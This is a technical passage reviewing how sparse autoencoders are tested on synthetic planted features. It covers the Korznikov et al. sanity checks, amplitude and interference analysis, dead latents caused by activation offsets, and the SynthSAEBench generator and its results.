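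As with the two groups of one-hot features, varying amplitudes can make the planted features identifiable. If the parent's amplitude has the same distribution with and without the child, the difference between the average sample with both features and the average sample with only the parent points exactly along the child's direction. The SAE loss does not use this regularity, so partial absorption can be a real error even though it lowers the loss.

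The best argument for the planted features is based on how people want to use SAEs. Someone who relies on a "starts with S" latent will miss "short", although the model uses the initial S in that word. A deception latent with similar gaps could fail to activate on some deceptive outputs. In a real network, experiments on what the model uses can help decide between two descriptions that reconstruct the data equally well. Such experiments aren't possible on artificial activation vectors, because no later computation uses them.

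Hedging and a wrong L0 are easier to judge. The mixed directions reconstruct the data imperfectly, and their error is lower than that of the planted directions only because the SAE has too few latents or cannot activate enough of them. When Chanin and colleagues added the missing latent for correlated features, or *Sparse but Wrong* set L0 to the planted value, the SAEs learned the planted directions. The mixed dictionary is still the better choice for someone who only wants the best reconstruction with five active latents, but its latents are not the features that generated the data.

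## Equal and long-tailed frequencies in a test of four sparse autoencoders

Chanin's small tests mostly removed interference to isolate the effect of dependent features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov and colleagues instead planted independent features and created strong interference by fitting 3,200 of them into 100 dimensions. They reported that SAEs recovered only 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance, and concluded that SAEs "fail at their core task". But one of the four SAE types they tested recovered nearly every feature when all were equally common.

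### Two versions of the same data

The generator follows the common recipe, with random directions and log-normal amplitudes with parameters 0 and 0.25. If 0.25 is the standard deviation of the logarithm, about 95% of the amplitudes lie between 0.61 and 1.63. Only the frequencies differ between the two versions:

- With equal frequencies, every feature has p = 0.00625.
- With long-tailed frequencies, p is log-uniform between 10^−5.5 and 10^−1.2, meaning that its logarithm is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The commonest features are active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million.

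Both versions had about 20 active features per sample. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so neither a shortage of latents nor an incorrect L0 can explain their errors.

Korznikov and colleagues tested a TopK SAE, a BatchTopK SAE, a Matryoshka SAE built on BatchTopK, and a JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each latent. They counted a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between it and its closest latent was above 0.8.

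| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 features | 297 features (9%) |
| JumpReLU | 3 features | 225 features (7%) |
| Matryoshka | 0.03%, or one feature | 7–9% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance when features had equal frequencies and 71% when frequencies were long-tailed. In the long-tailed data, almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

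TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the data contain enough information to find the planted directions, so the other three SAEs must have failed because of their design or training. The generator doesn't obviously favor TopK. The number of active features varies between samples, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK can adapt to this, whereas TopK always uses 20 latents. Korznikov and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that TopK's simpler rule may be more stable. Starting a BatchTopK SAE at the planted directions would help show whether its training had settled on a poor solution.

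### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

An SAE that has found only three of 3,200 features can still explain 67% of the variance, because even random directions can explain much of it. Among 3,200 random directions unrelated to the planted ones, the closest to any given sample has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so subtracting the sample's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. If every further step did as well, 20 steps would leave 0.88²⁰, or about 8%. A step-by-step search through an arbitrary dictionary could therefore explain roughly 90% of the variance. An SAE's encoder will do worse because it has to choose its latents in a single step, but an explained variance of 67% still doesn't show that its dictionary is correct.

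Reconstruction can improve as feature recovery gets worse. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the hidden activations of a small network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions.

| Active latents (k) | Reconstruction loss | Share of stored features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 0.23 |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 0.11 |

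Eight independent directions can build any vector in eight dimensions if coefficients can have either sign, and nine can be enough if they can't be negative. Training an autoencoder with 13 active latents therefore puts little pressure on it to find the planted directions.

At a fixed k, reconstruction may still help to choose between architectures. In a later version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues reran the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features and Zipf frequencies. At k = 20, explained variance and MMCS ranked the four architectures in the same order: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka.

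| SAE, k = 20 | Explained variance | MMCS |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

At k = 100, the two rankings differed only in the order of BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which had nearly equal scores. Both times, the SAE with the best reconstruction also had the best features, even though explained variance was a poor measure of how many features an SAE had found.

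### Counting features or counting firings

The 9% figure gives a feature that is active in three samples per million the same weight as one that is active in 60,000. Korznikov and colleagues do not report a score weighted by frequency, but it can be estimated from their generator. For log-uniform frequencies over this range, the commonest fraction f of the features accounts for the following share of all firings:

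(1 − e^(−9.9f)) / (1 − e^(−9.9))

Here 9.9 is the natural logarithm of 10^4.3, the ratio between the highest and lowest frequencies. If each SAE recovered exactly the commonest features, the results would be:

| SAE | Share of features | Share of firings |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 7% | about 50% |
| BatchTopK | 9% | about 60% |
| TopK | 43% | about 99% |

These figures are upper limits, since an SAE that misses a common feature and finds a rarer one covers fewer firings. About 12 of the roughly 20 features active in a typical sample have a matching latent in the BatchTopK SAE. Nearly all of them have one in the TopK SAE, and only about one sample in four contains a feature without a match.

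Which score is better depends on the purpose. The weighted score is suited to describing what a typical sample contains. But an SAE that misses 57% of the features is inadequate for finding a rare, dangerous feature, even if the missed features produce only 1% of the firings.

The unweighted score also depends heavily on how many rare features the experimenter plants. Suppose the generator had 3,200 more features, each active in one in a million samples. They would add only 0.003 active features per sample, so the data would hardly change. But a BatchTopK SAE that found the same 297 features would recover 4.6% of the features instead of 9%.

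Weighting features by how often they fire does not improve the results of the three SAEs that failed on the equal-frequency data, because every feature there fires equally often. The equal-frequency result is therefore the stronger evidence against them. In the long-tailed data, the features that BatchTopK recovered contribute at most about 59% of the variance, but BatchTopK explained 71%. Part of its reconstruction must therefore come from latents that don't closely match any feature, or from matched latents that fire when their feature is absent.

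### A more crowded space than in real SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 times as many features as dimensions because SAEs for language models often have 32 latents per dimension. They present the synthetic test as simpler than real data, so failure on it would be a bad sign for SAEs on language models. But the test's difficulty also depends on how many features are active at once.

The proof by O'Neill and colleagues used a rough rule from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The rule is that the number of dimensions should be at least k ln(N/k), up to a constant factor. The table applies it to three generators and to the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, treating latents as features.

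| Data | Active (k) | Features (N) | k ln(N/k) | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, synthetic | 20 | 3,200 | 101 | 100 |
| Conjecture, first version | 5 | 512 | 23 | 256 |
| Tang and colleagues | 10 | 1,000 | 46 | 768 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 160 | 73,728 | 981 | 2,304 |

By this yardstick, the synthetic data are at the limit, while the real SAEs have more than twice as many dimensions as it requires. With seven active features instead of 20, the generator would have matched the Gemma SAEs in both respects. The comparison is imprecise because nobody knows how many features are really active in Gemma, but it undermines the argument that an SAE that fails on the synthetic data would surely fail on a language model.

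The yardstick applies to reading features from a known dictionary, not to learning the dictionary. TopK learned nearly all the directions despite the crowding, but its 99.9% score covers only the directions. With interference of about 0.45 per reading, even an encoder matched to the planted directions would often activate the wrong latents.

Peng and colleagues show that a sparse dictionary recovers a feature if the feature's frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary. With one latent per planted feature, every feature fits, so all 3,200 meet this condition. But the theorem also requires a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. The planted features can reconstruct these data perfectly, so an SAE that leaves 29% of the variance unexplained does not meet that requirement, and its failure does not contradict the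 theorem.

### Too few firings or too little training

The paper gives the training length for real activations, 500 million tokens, but not for the synthetic data. This matters because the number of times an SAE sees a feature varies enormously. If the SAEs recovered the commonest features first, their results imply the following numbers of firings per million samples:

| Feature | Firings per million samples |
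|---|---|
| Rarest recovered by BatchTopK, long-tailed | 25,000 |
| Any feature, equal frequencies | 6,250 |
| Rarest recovered by TopK, long-tailed | 890 |
| Rarest planted, long-tailed | 3 |

BatchTopK's two results could thus have the same explanation. In the long-tailed data, it learned only features that were at least four times as common as any feature in the equal-frequency data. If only the number of firings mattered, training four times as long might have been enough for it to learn the equal-frequency features too. The rarest features in the long-tailed data would need about 280 times as many samples to fire as many times as the rarest ones TopK recovered. In batches of 4,098 samples, the size used for the real activations, each of these features appears about once every 77 batches.

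More samples can also fail to help if training doesn't find the right solution. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves how many samples are enough to determine a dictionary uniquely, but leaves open the question of when learning algorithms converge.

There is some evidence that SAEs trained on real networks take much longer to learn feature directions than to learn to reconstruct activations. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was fairly close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features met a strict matching criterion, rising to 29% at 50 million tokens. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained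 SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, while the similarity between TopK SAEs with different random starts kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

Both measure agreement between SAEs, and two SAEs can agree on a wrong direction, as Marks and colleagues found with planted features. But they suggest that it is risky to stop training when the reconstruction loss levels off. A test of SAEs on rare planted features should report recovery at several training lengths, so that readers can see whether recovery was still rising when training stopped.

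### Frozen baselines on real activations

The second half of the paper asks whether the usual scores can distinguish a trained SAE from one that could not learn freely. Korznikov and colleagues built three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns freely.
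- The frozen encoder keeps its random reading directions. The thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these on one layer of Llama 3 8B and two layers of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160. For each baseline, it shows the better of two random initializations. Probing is the text classification test, run here with one or five latents. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

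| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with the best baseline for each score, so the baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing come from different baselines. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every score. The frozen decoder does almost as well at probing with one latent but much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder has the opposite pattern. With five latents, all three baselines score lower than the trained SAE.

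The baselines are also less random than they sound. The two with restricted decoders have a trained encoder, which determines when a latent fires, and both interpretability and probing scores depend on when latents fire. To score interpretability, a language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will. The soft-frozen SAE scored within 0.03 of the trained SAE on this measure. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The near-equal interpretability scores are therefore compatible with the encoder having learned a great deal.

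The soft-frozen constraint also doesn't prevent a latent from moving towards a real feature. It allows a cosine as low as 0.8 between a latent and its starting direction, which is a rotation of 37 degrees. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, and rotating that direction 37 degrees towards the feature raises the cosine to about 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any latent reaching a given feature exactly is below 10^−315, but a latent with a cosine of 0.67 is still far closer to the feature than a random direction would be.

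Some of the scores also hardly separate good SAEs from useless ones. One JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder collapsed on Llama, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy of 0.5, which is chance. It still scored 0.485 for causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Nearly matching the trained SAE at editing on that layer is therefore little evidence that a baseline works well.

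This supports the paper's criticism of the scores, but it weakens any conclusion about the features. If a test can barely detect a broken SAE, similar results for trained and restricted SAEs are not evidence that the trained ones learned nothing.

### From weak scores to missing features

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs improve their reconstruction by slightly adjusting random directions instead of discovering features, and they call this lazy training. After 5% of training, most latents in one JumpReLU SAE still pointed close to their starting directions, but its explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. But results from Liu and from Ghosh and colleagues suggest that directions can keep changing long after reconstruction has nearly stopped improving, so a snapshot at 5% is weak evidence about the final dictionary.

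Comparing SAEs with different random starts is a better test of this idea. Suppose two soft-frozen SAEs each had a latent with a cosine of 0.67 to the same feature. The two latents would typically have a cosine of only about 0.45 with each other, because the rest of each direction comes from a different random start. Fully trained SAEs often agree much more closely. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of different sizes on text embeddings from Google's Gemini model. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of five larger SAEs. Small adjustments to random directions could not produce this. Even the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found is far more than lazy training alone would produce.

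Korznikov and colleagues also ran the frozen baselines with TopK on Gemma, and again the restricted versions scored close to the trained one. We can't tell from these scores whether TopK found the features in Gemma, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that TopK's success on the synthetic data was an artifact of a simplified setting. TopK's drop from 99.9% to 43% when frequencies became unequal is better evidence that this success may not carry over to language models.

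In the abstract of the version listed for the 2026 ICML conference, Korznikov and colleagues no longer say that SAEs fail at their core task. They now report that three of the four architectures recovered only 7–9% of the features, and conclude that current metrics are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features". Both halves of the paper support this narrower claim, which does not depend on whether the synthetic data resemble a language model.

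## Amplitude, or how strongly the planted features fire

In Korznikov and colleagues' data, 20 active features share only 100 dimensions, so interference makes every feature hard to read. Features are easier to read when they fire strongly, because weak firings can disappear in the interference.

### Amplitude rules in use

Generators differ in whether they produce weak firings and whether coefficients can be negative. The table counts a firing as weak if its size is less than a quarter of the average size under the same rule. For example, in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou add 0.5 to the absolute value of a standard normal draw, so none of the firings are weak.

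| Amplitude rule | Used by | Negative coefficients | Weak firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | Elhage and colleagues, Conjecture | none | 12.5% |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | Elhage and colleagues, for absolute values | half | 12.5% |
| Standard normal | O'Neill and colleagues | half | 16% |
| Half-normal plus 0.5 | Simon and colleagues | none | none |
| Log-normal, parameters 0 and 0.25 | Korznikov and colleagues | none | practically none |
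| Shifted exponential | Tang and colleagues | none | 0 to 22%, depending on the minimum |
| Rectified Gaussian, mean 4 to 5 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | none | well under 1% |

A uniform distribution makes every size up to the maximum equally likely, including sizes close to zero. A normal distribution centered at zero makes values near zero the most likely. Negative coefficients make sense only if a feature has a meaningful opposite, as hot has cold.

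The shifted exponential adds an exponential draw to a fixed minimum. Firings just above the minimum are the most common, and a few are very strong. Tang and colleagues list neither the minimum nor the scale among their default settings, so readers can't tell how many firings are weak.

A rectified Gaussian is a draw from a normal distribution with negative values set to zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use standard deviations around 0.5, so their amplitudes are nearly constant. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives all active features the same weight.

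In some generators, changing how often a feature fires unintentionally changes its amplitude too. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes a variant of the generator from *Toy Models of Superposition* that draws a value uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps it only if it exceeds a threshold S. A feature is then active with probability p = 1 − S, and its amplitudes lie between S and 1. At p = 0.5 they range from 0.5 to 1, and at p = 0.1 from 0.9 to 1. Rarer features are therefore also stronger and less variable, so an experimenter cannot attribute the results to rarity alone. Drawing the amplitude separately from whether the feature is active avoids this problem.

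### Interference as noise

The dot product of an activation vector with the direction of feature i is

dᵢ · x = bᵢaᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼaⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ),

where the sum runs over all other features. The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference. If the directions are random, each dot product dᵢ · dⱼ averages 0 and has a variance of 1/D. The contributions of different features are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up. On average about L0 features are active, and each adds E[a²]/D. The typical size of the noise is therefore

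√(L0 × E[a²] / D) = a √(L0/D),

where a is the root mean square amplitude, √E[a²]. This is close to the average amplitude unless amplitudes vary widely. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the same dependence on the number of active features and dimensions.

Better spacing helps only when there are few features per dimension. The noise variance in Guo and colleagues' theory includes an extra factor, (N − D)/(N − 1), which corresponds to the smallest average overlap that N directions can have. This factor reduces the noise's standard deviation by 29% for 100 features in 50 dimensions, but by only 2% for 16,384 features in 768. The noise formula also requires features to be sparse and at most weakly correlated, the conditions under which Prieto and colleagues describe interference as unstructured noise.

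A tool's ability to detect a firing depends on the firing's amplitude relative to the noise and on the number of inactive features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) explains that interference causes false positives on inactive features and false negatives on active ones. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's large generator, a threshold halfway between 0 and the typical amplitude of 4.5 would produce false positives for only 0.9% of inactive features. But with more than 16,000 inactive features, that is about 140 false positives per sample, compared with 34 real firings.

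The next table sets the threshold higher, at one false positive per sample.

| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 34 | 20 |
| D | 768 | 100 |
| Typical amplitude | 4.5 | 1 |
| Noise | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Threshold | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Detected firings of typical amplitude | 82% | 12% |

A firing exactly at the threshold has an even chance of detection. Most firings in SynthSAEBench are stronger than that, but only about 5% of firings in the other generator are. These figures apply when each feature is read along its planted direction. A trained readout can do better by using a direction that avoids the most common features, as can sparse coding by estimating all features together.

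Learning a feature's direction is easier than detecting one of its firings because noise averages out over many samples. This is why a TopK SAE could learn nearly all the directions in Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency data.

### Why a minimum amplitude makes a test easier

A minimum amplitude leaves a gap between inactive features and the weakest active ones. In the generator of Simon and colleagues, five features are active in 50 dimensions, and each has 0.5 added to its amplitude. Without that addition, the noise from interfering features would be 0.32, and 25% of firings would be weaker than that. Adding 0.5 strengthens the interfering features too, raising the noise to 0.45, but every firing is then stronger than the noise. The minimum can also keep firings above λ/2, the amplitude below which an L1 penalty suppresses them. Good results on such data therefore don't show that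 an SAE can detect weak firings.

The opposite problem occurs when some features are always weak. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) planted 1,024 features in 256 dimensions to test whether BatchTopK favors rare strong features over common weak ones. The features were split into four groups, each combining a frequency of 0.02 or 0.20 with coefficients drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 or 0.2.

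A rare strong feature in this generator adds 2.5 times as much variance as a common weak one, although it fires only a tenth as often. The noise is about 0.4, so about 95% of the weak features' firings are smaller than the noise. The weak features make up half the dictionary but contribute only 4% of its variance. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 99% of the variance, but Oozeer and colleagues had not yet measured which features it recovered. If it missed the weak ones, the reason could be their low amplitude rather than competition from rare strong features.

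### More variable amplitudes in SynthSAEBench

To test the effect of variability, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave all features the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10, while keeping the SAEs' L0 at 25. Every type of SAE got a higher MCC, which scores directions, but a lower F1 score, which scores firings. Explained variance also fell at high standard deviations.

The noise formula explains why the two scores moved apart. The table applies it to a feature whose mean is 4.5 before negative values are set to zero. The calculation ignores the effects of nested features.

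| | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| Firings weaker than the noise | practically none | 40% |
| Firings more than six times as strong as the noise | about 1% | 21% |

At a standard deviation of 10, the strongest 21% of firings supply about three-quarters of the total squared amplitude. Squared error therefore depends mostly on them, and they reveal the planted direction clearly. F1 counts every firing equally, so the many weak firings lower it.

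Some of these firings may be impossible to detect. At a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the draws are negative and become zero. The paper counts a feature as active whenever its switch is on, whatever its amplitude. If the code does the same, about a third of the firings it counts add nothing to the activation vector, and even a tool that made no mistakes would have a recall of about 0.67 and an F1 of about 0.8. Part of the fall in F1 would then come from the generator.

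The zeros also reduce the number of features present in a sample from 34 to about 23. The ablation therefore changed how well the SAEs' L0 matched the data, which can itself affect the directions the SAEs learn.

At high standard deviations, the plain L1 SAE had the best MCC of the types tested. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they do not know why. With the default amplitudes, the Matryoshka SAE had the best MCC, so the choice of amplitudes can change which type of SAE appears to learn the best directions.

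### A constant offset that kills latents

An offset is like a feature that is active in every sample with the same amplitude, so it adds no variance and carries no information about the sample. Yet Simon and colleagues found that a large offset can prevent an SAE from learning the planted features.

Their generator, with exactly five of 100 features active in 50 dimensions, adds a constant to one coordinate. They measured the severity of the offset as

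γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where μ is the average activation vector and σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. By changing the constant, they varied γ from about 1 to 50. With these amplitudes, ‖σ‖ is about 3.1, so γ = 20 requires an offset of about 63, nearly 50 times the average amplitude. Without the added constant, γ would be only about 0.2.

The problem starts before training. Each latent begins with a random encoder direction w and no bias, so its value before the activation function is

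w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

Part of a latent's input is the same for every sample, and only the rest responds to the features. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate gets an extra 10 in every sample and is always active. A latent with a weight of −0.01 loses 10 in every sample and never activates. This dead latent receives no gradient, so its encoder weights cannot improve.

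For random encoder directions, both parts are roughly normally distributed, and the standard deviation of the fixed part is γ times that of the varying part. In 100,000 samples, the varying part reaches about C = 4.26 of its own standard deviations. If the fixed part is more negative than this, the latent is dead. The probability is

Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a TopK SAE, a latent also has to be among the k largest at least once. The probability of death is then approximately Φ(t − C/γ), where t is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability k divided by the number of latents.

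| γ | Negative in every sample | Never among the top 5 of 100 | Never among the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 79% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 89% | 98% |
| 20 | 42% | 92% | 99% |
| 50 | 47% | 94% | 99% |

In the synthetic data, the number of dead latents rose steadily with γ. The share of latents that were negative in every sample followed the first formula closely and leveled off near 50%. The TopK formula fit well for γ above 3.

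Training revives some of these latents. At γ = 20, latents with positive values that had never made the top k recovered within about 200,000 steps, as competing latents' values shrank. Latents that were always negative could recover only if the SAE's bias learned the offset. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these latents stayed dead. At γ = 30 or more, the bias had learned only 50–70% of the offset after two million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

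The bias learns slowly partly because the active latents learn the offset first. When the input is large, a small change in an encoder weight has a larger effect than the same change in a bias. Once the active latents reconstruct the offset, little error is left for the bias to correct. With all other weights frozen, the bias learned 99% of the offset within about 120,000 steps at γ = 20. In normal training, it had learned only 87% after a million steps.

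Starting the bias at the center of the data fixes the problem by removing the offset before the data reaches the encoder. At γ = 40, this almost eliminated dead latents, cut the reconstruction error by a factor of about ten and raised the MMCS from 0.38 to 0.97. A hundred random directions in 50 dimensions would score about 0.35, so the uncentered SAE had learned almost nothing about the planted directions. The features were equally identifiable in both cases, so the failure came from the starting point of training.

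### The check on real models

Simon and colleagues then measured γ in 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genome models. Layers with a higher γ tended to have more dead latents at the start of training, with rank correlations of 0.82 for latents that were always negative and 0.89 for those that never made the top k. Centering reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start from 83% to almost none in the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3, which predicts molecular structures. It made little difference in GPT-2, a language model with a low γ.

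Centering also improved what the SAEs learned. In ESM3, a centered SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

The absolute size of the offset matters too. A layer of AlphaFold3 and one of ESM3 both had a γ of about 15 and began with about 98% dead latents, but the offset was 160 times larger in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training without centering, 98% of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3. Multiplying all synthetic activation vectors by the same number could therefore change an SAE's results, even though it leaves γ and the planted directions unchanged.

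Real activations also had a complication that the generator lacked, because in four of the 19 models a few tokens with extremely large activations distorted the average. For one layer of the language model ModernBERT, centering on the average raised the share of dead latents from 55% to 89%. Centering on the geometric median, which extreme samples affect much less, reduced the share to zero.

The other complication was variance concentrated in very few directions. In the genome model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components contained 99% of the variance. TopK selected the latents aligned with those components in every sample, and even after centering, 73% of latents were dead at the start. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction eliminated these dead latents.

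## A large standard generator, SynthSAEBench

Each of the tests so far used its own generator, which makes the results hard to compare. In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench as a shared alternative. It has 16,384 features and combines superposition, unequal frequencies, correlation and nesting. Anyone can download the standard version or change its settings.

### How the generator draws a sample

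The feature directions start as random unit vectors, and a short optimization then slightly reduces their overlaps. For each sample, the generator takes these steps:

1. Draw a number gᵢ for every feature from a standard normal distribution, with correlations between features.
2. Switch feature i on if gᵢ exceeds τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For a frequency of 0.05, this threshold is 1.64, which a standard normal number exceeds 5% of the time.
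3. Draw an amplitude for each active feature from a normal distribution, and set negative values to zero.
4. Switch off every child whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are on, keep one of them at random.
5. Multiply each remaining child's amplitude by its parent's amplitude, divided by the parent's average amplitude.
6. Add up the active features and a constant offset.

The thresholds determine how often features are active, and the correlations determine which ones are active together, so an experimenter can change either without changing the other.

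A full correlation matrix for 16,384 features would have about 268 million entries. The generator instead uses r random factors that all features share:

gᵢ = Σₖ Fᵢₖεₖ + √δᵢ ηᵢ

Here εₖ is the value of factor k in this sample, and ηᵢ is noise that affects only feature i. The weights Fᵢₖ come from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and δᵢ = 1 − Σₖ Fᵢₖ² keeps the variance of gᵢ at 1. Two features are correlated if they have similar weights on the same factors.

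The correlation between two of these numbers is weak, typically about s²√r in size, which is 0.05 with the standard settings of r = 25 and s = 0.1. If two features each have a frequency of 0.01, a correlation of 0.05 makes them fire together about 1.4 times as often as they would by chance, but each is still active in only 1.4% of the samples where the other is active. The trees create much stronger dependence.

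Step 5 is meant to reflect that a "golden retriever" feature should be stronger when the "dog" feature is stronger. If a parent with an average amplitude of 5 fires at 6, its child's amplitude grows by a factor of 1.2. The rule also makes absorption easier. When a child's amplitude varies little on its own, the ratio between parent and child stays nearly constant, so a single latent can reconstruct both at any strength.

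### Keeping a child's frequency on target

Step 4 makes children rarer than intended, so the generator raises their probabilities beforehand. Suppose a parent has a frequency of 0.2 and four mutually exclusive children, each with a target frequency of 0.04.

When the parent is active, each child should be active with probability 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, which is the child's target frequency divided by the parent's frequency. But the children also compete. An average of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of a child's siblings are on at the same time, so the generator multiplies the child's probability by 1 + 0.6, which gives 0.32.

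| Correction | Probability in step 2 | Child's final frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.0075 |
| For the parent | 0.20 | 0.0295 |
| For the parent and siblings | 0.32 | 0.0393 |

The result is close to the target of 0.04. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the correction is approximate but substantially improves the match between intended and actual frequencies.

However, it cannot work when the children's targets add up to more than the parent's frequency, as they usually do in the standard configuration. The rarest parent at the top of a tree has a target of about 0.033, and its four children have targets of about 0.013 each, or 0.053 in total. Only one child can be active at a time, and only when the parent is, so their combined frequency can't exceed 0.033 and each child ends up at about 0.008.

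For a Zipf curve rescaled to run from 0.4 to 0.0005, the targets of all 16,384 features add up to about 59. Applying the tree rules to these targets gives an average of about 34 active features, the figure Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report. By the same calculation, when the top feature of a tree is active, a complete chain of four features down to the lowest level is active about 87% of the time, so parents rarely appear without a child.

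### The standard configuration

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 |
| Target frequencies | Zipf with exponent 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.0005 |
| Active features per sample | 34 on average |
| Trees | 128, with four children per parent and three levels below the top |
| Features in trees | 10,880, with all siblings mutually exclusive |
| Features outside trees | 5,504 |
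| Average amplitude | 5 for the most common feature, falling to 4 for the rarest |
| Length of the offset | 0.5 |
| Recommended SAE | 4,096 latents, trained on 200 million samples |

Training an SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip. A feature with a frequency of 0.0005 is active about 100,000 times during training, so a lack of examples is unlikely to explain why the SAE misses it.

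The recommended SAE has one latent for every four features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. The 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of the 34 that are active in an average sample.

### Results for five types of SAE

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with L0 values from 15 to 45, using five random seeds for each. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, the two types with a sparsity penalty, they adjusted the penalty automatically during training to reach the chosen L0.

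One type, the Matching Pursuit SAE, has no separate encoder. It finds the latent whose direction best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. The table shows the results for an L0 of 25 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list in the benchmark's documentation.

| SAE | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
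| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The Matryoshka SAE has the best latents by every measure, although three other types explain more variance. Matching Pursuit reconstructs the data best but has the worst F1.

Much of this contrast follows from the width of the SAEs. By a rough calculation from the settings, an SAE that perfectly represented only the 4,096 most common features would explain about 77% of the variance. The Matryoshka SAE's 78% is close to what this ideal SAE would achieve. To explain 84%, an SAE has to use its latents to reconstruct features that have no latent of their own.

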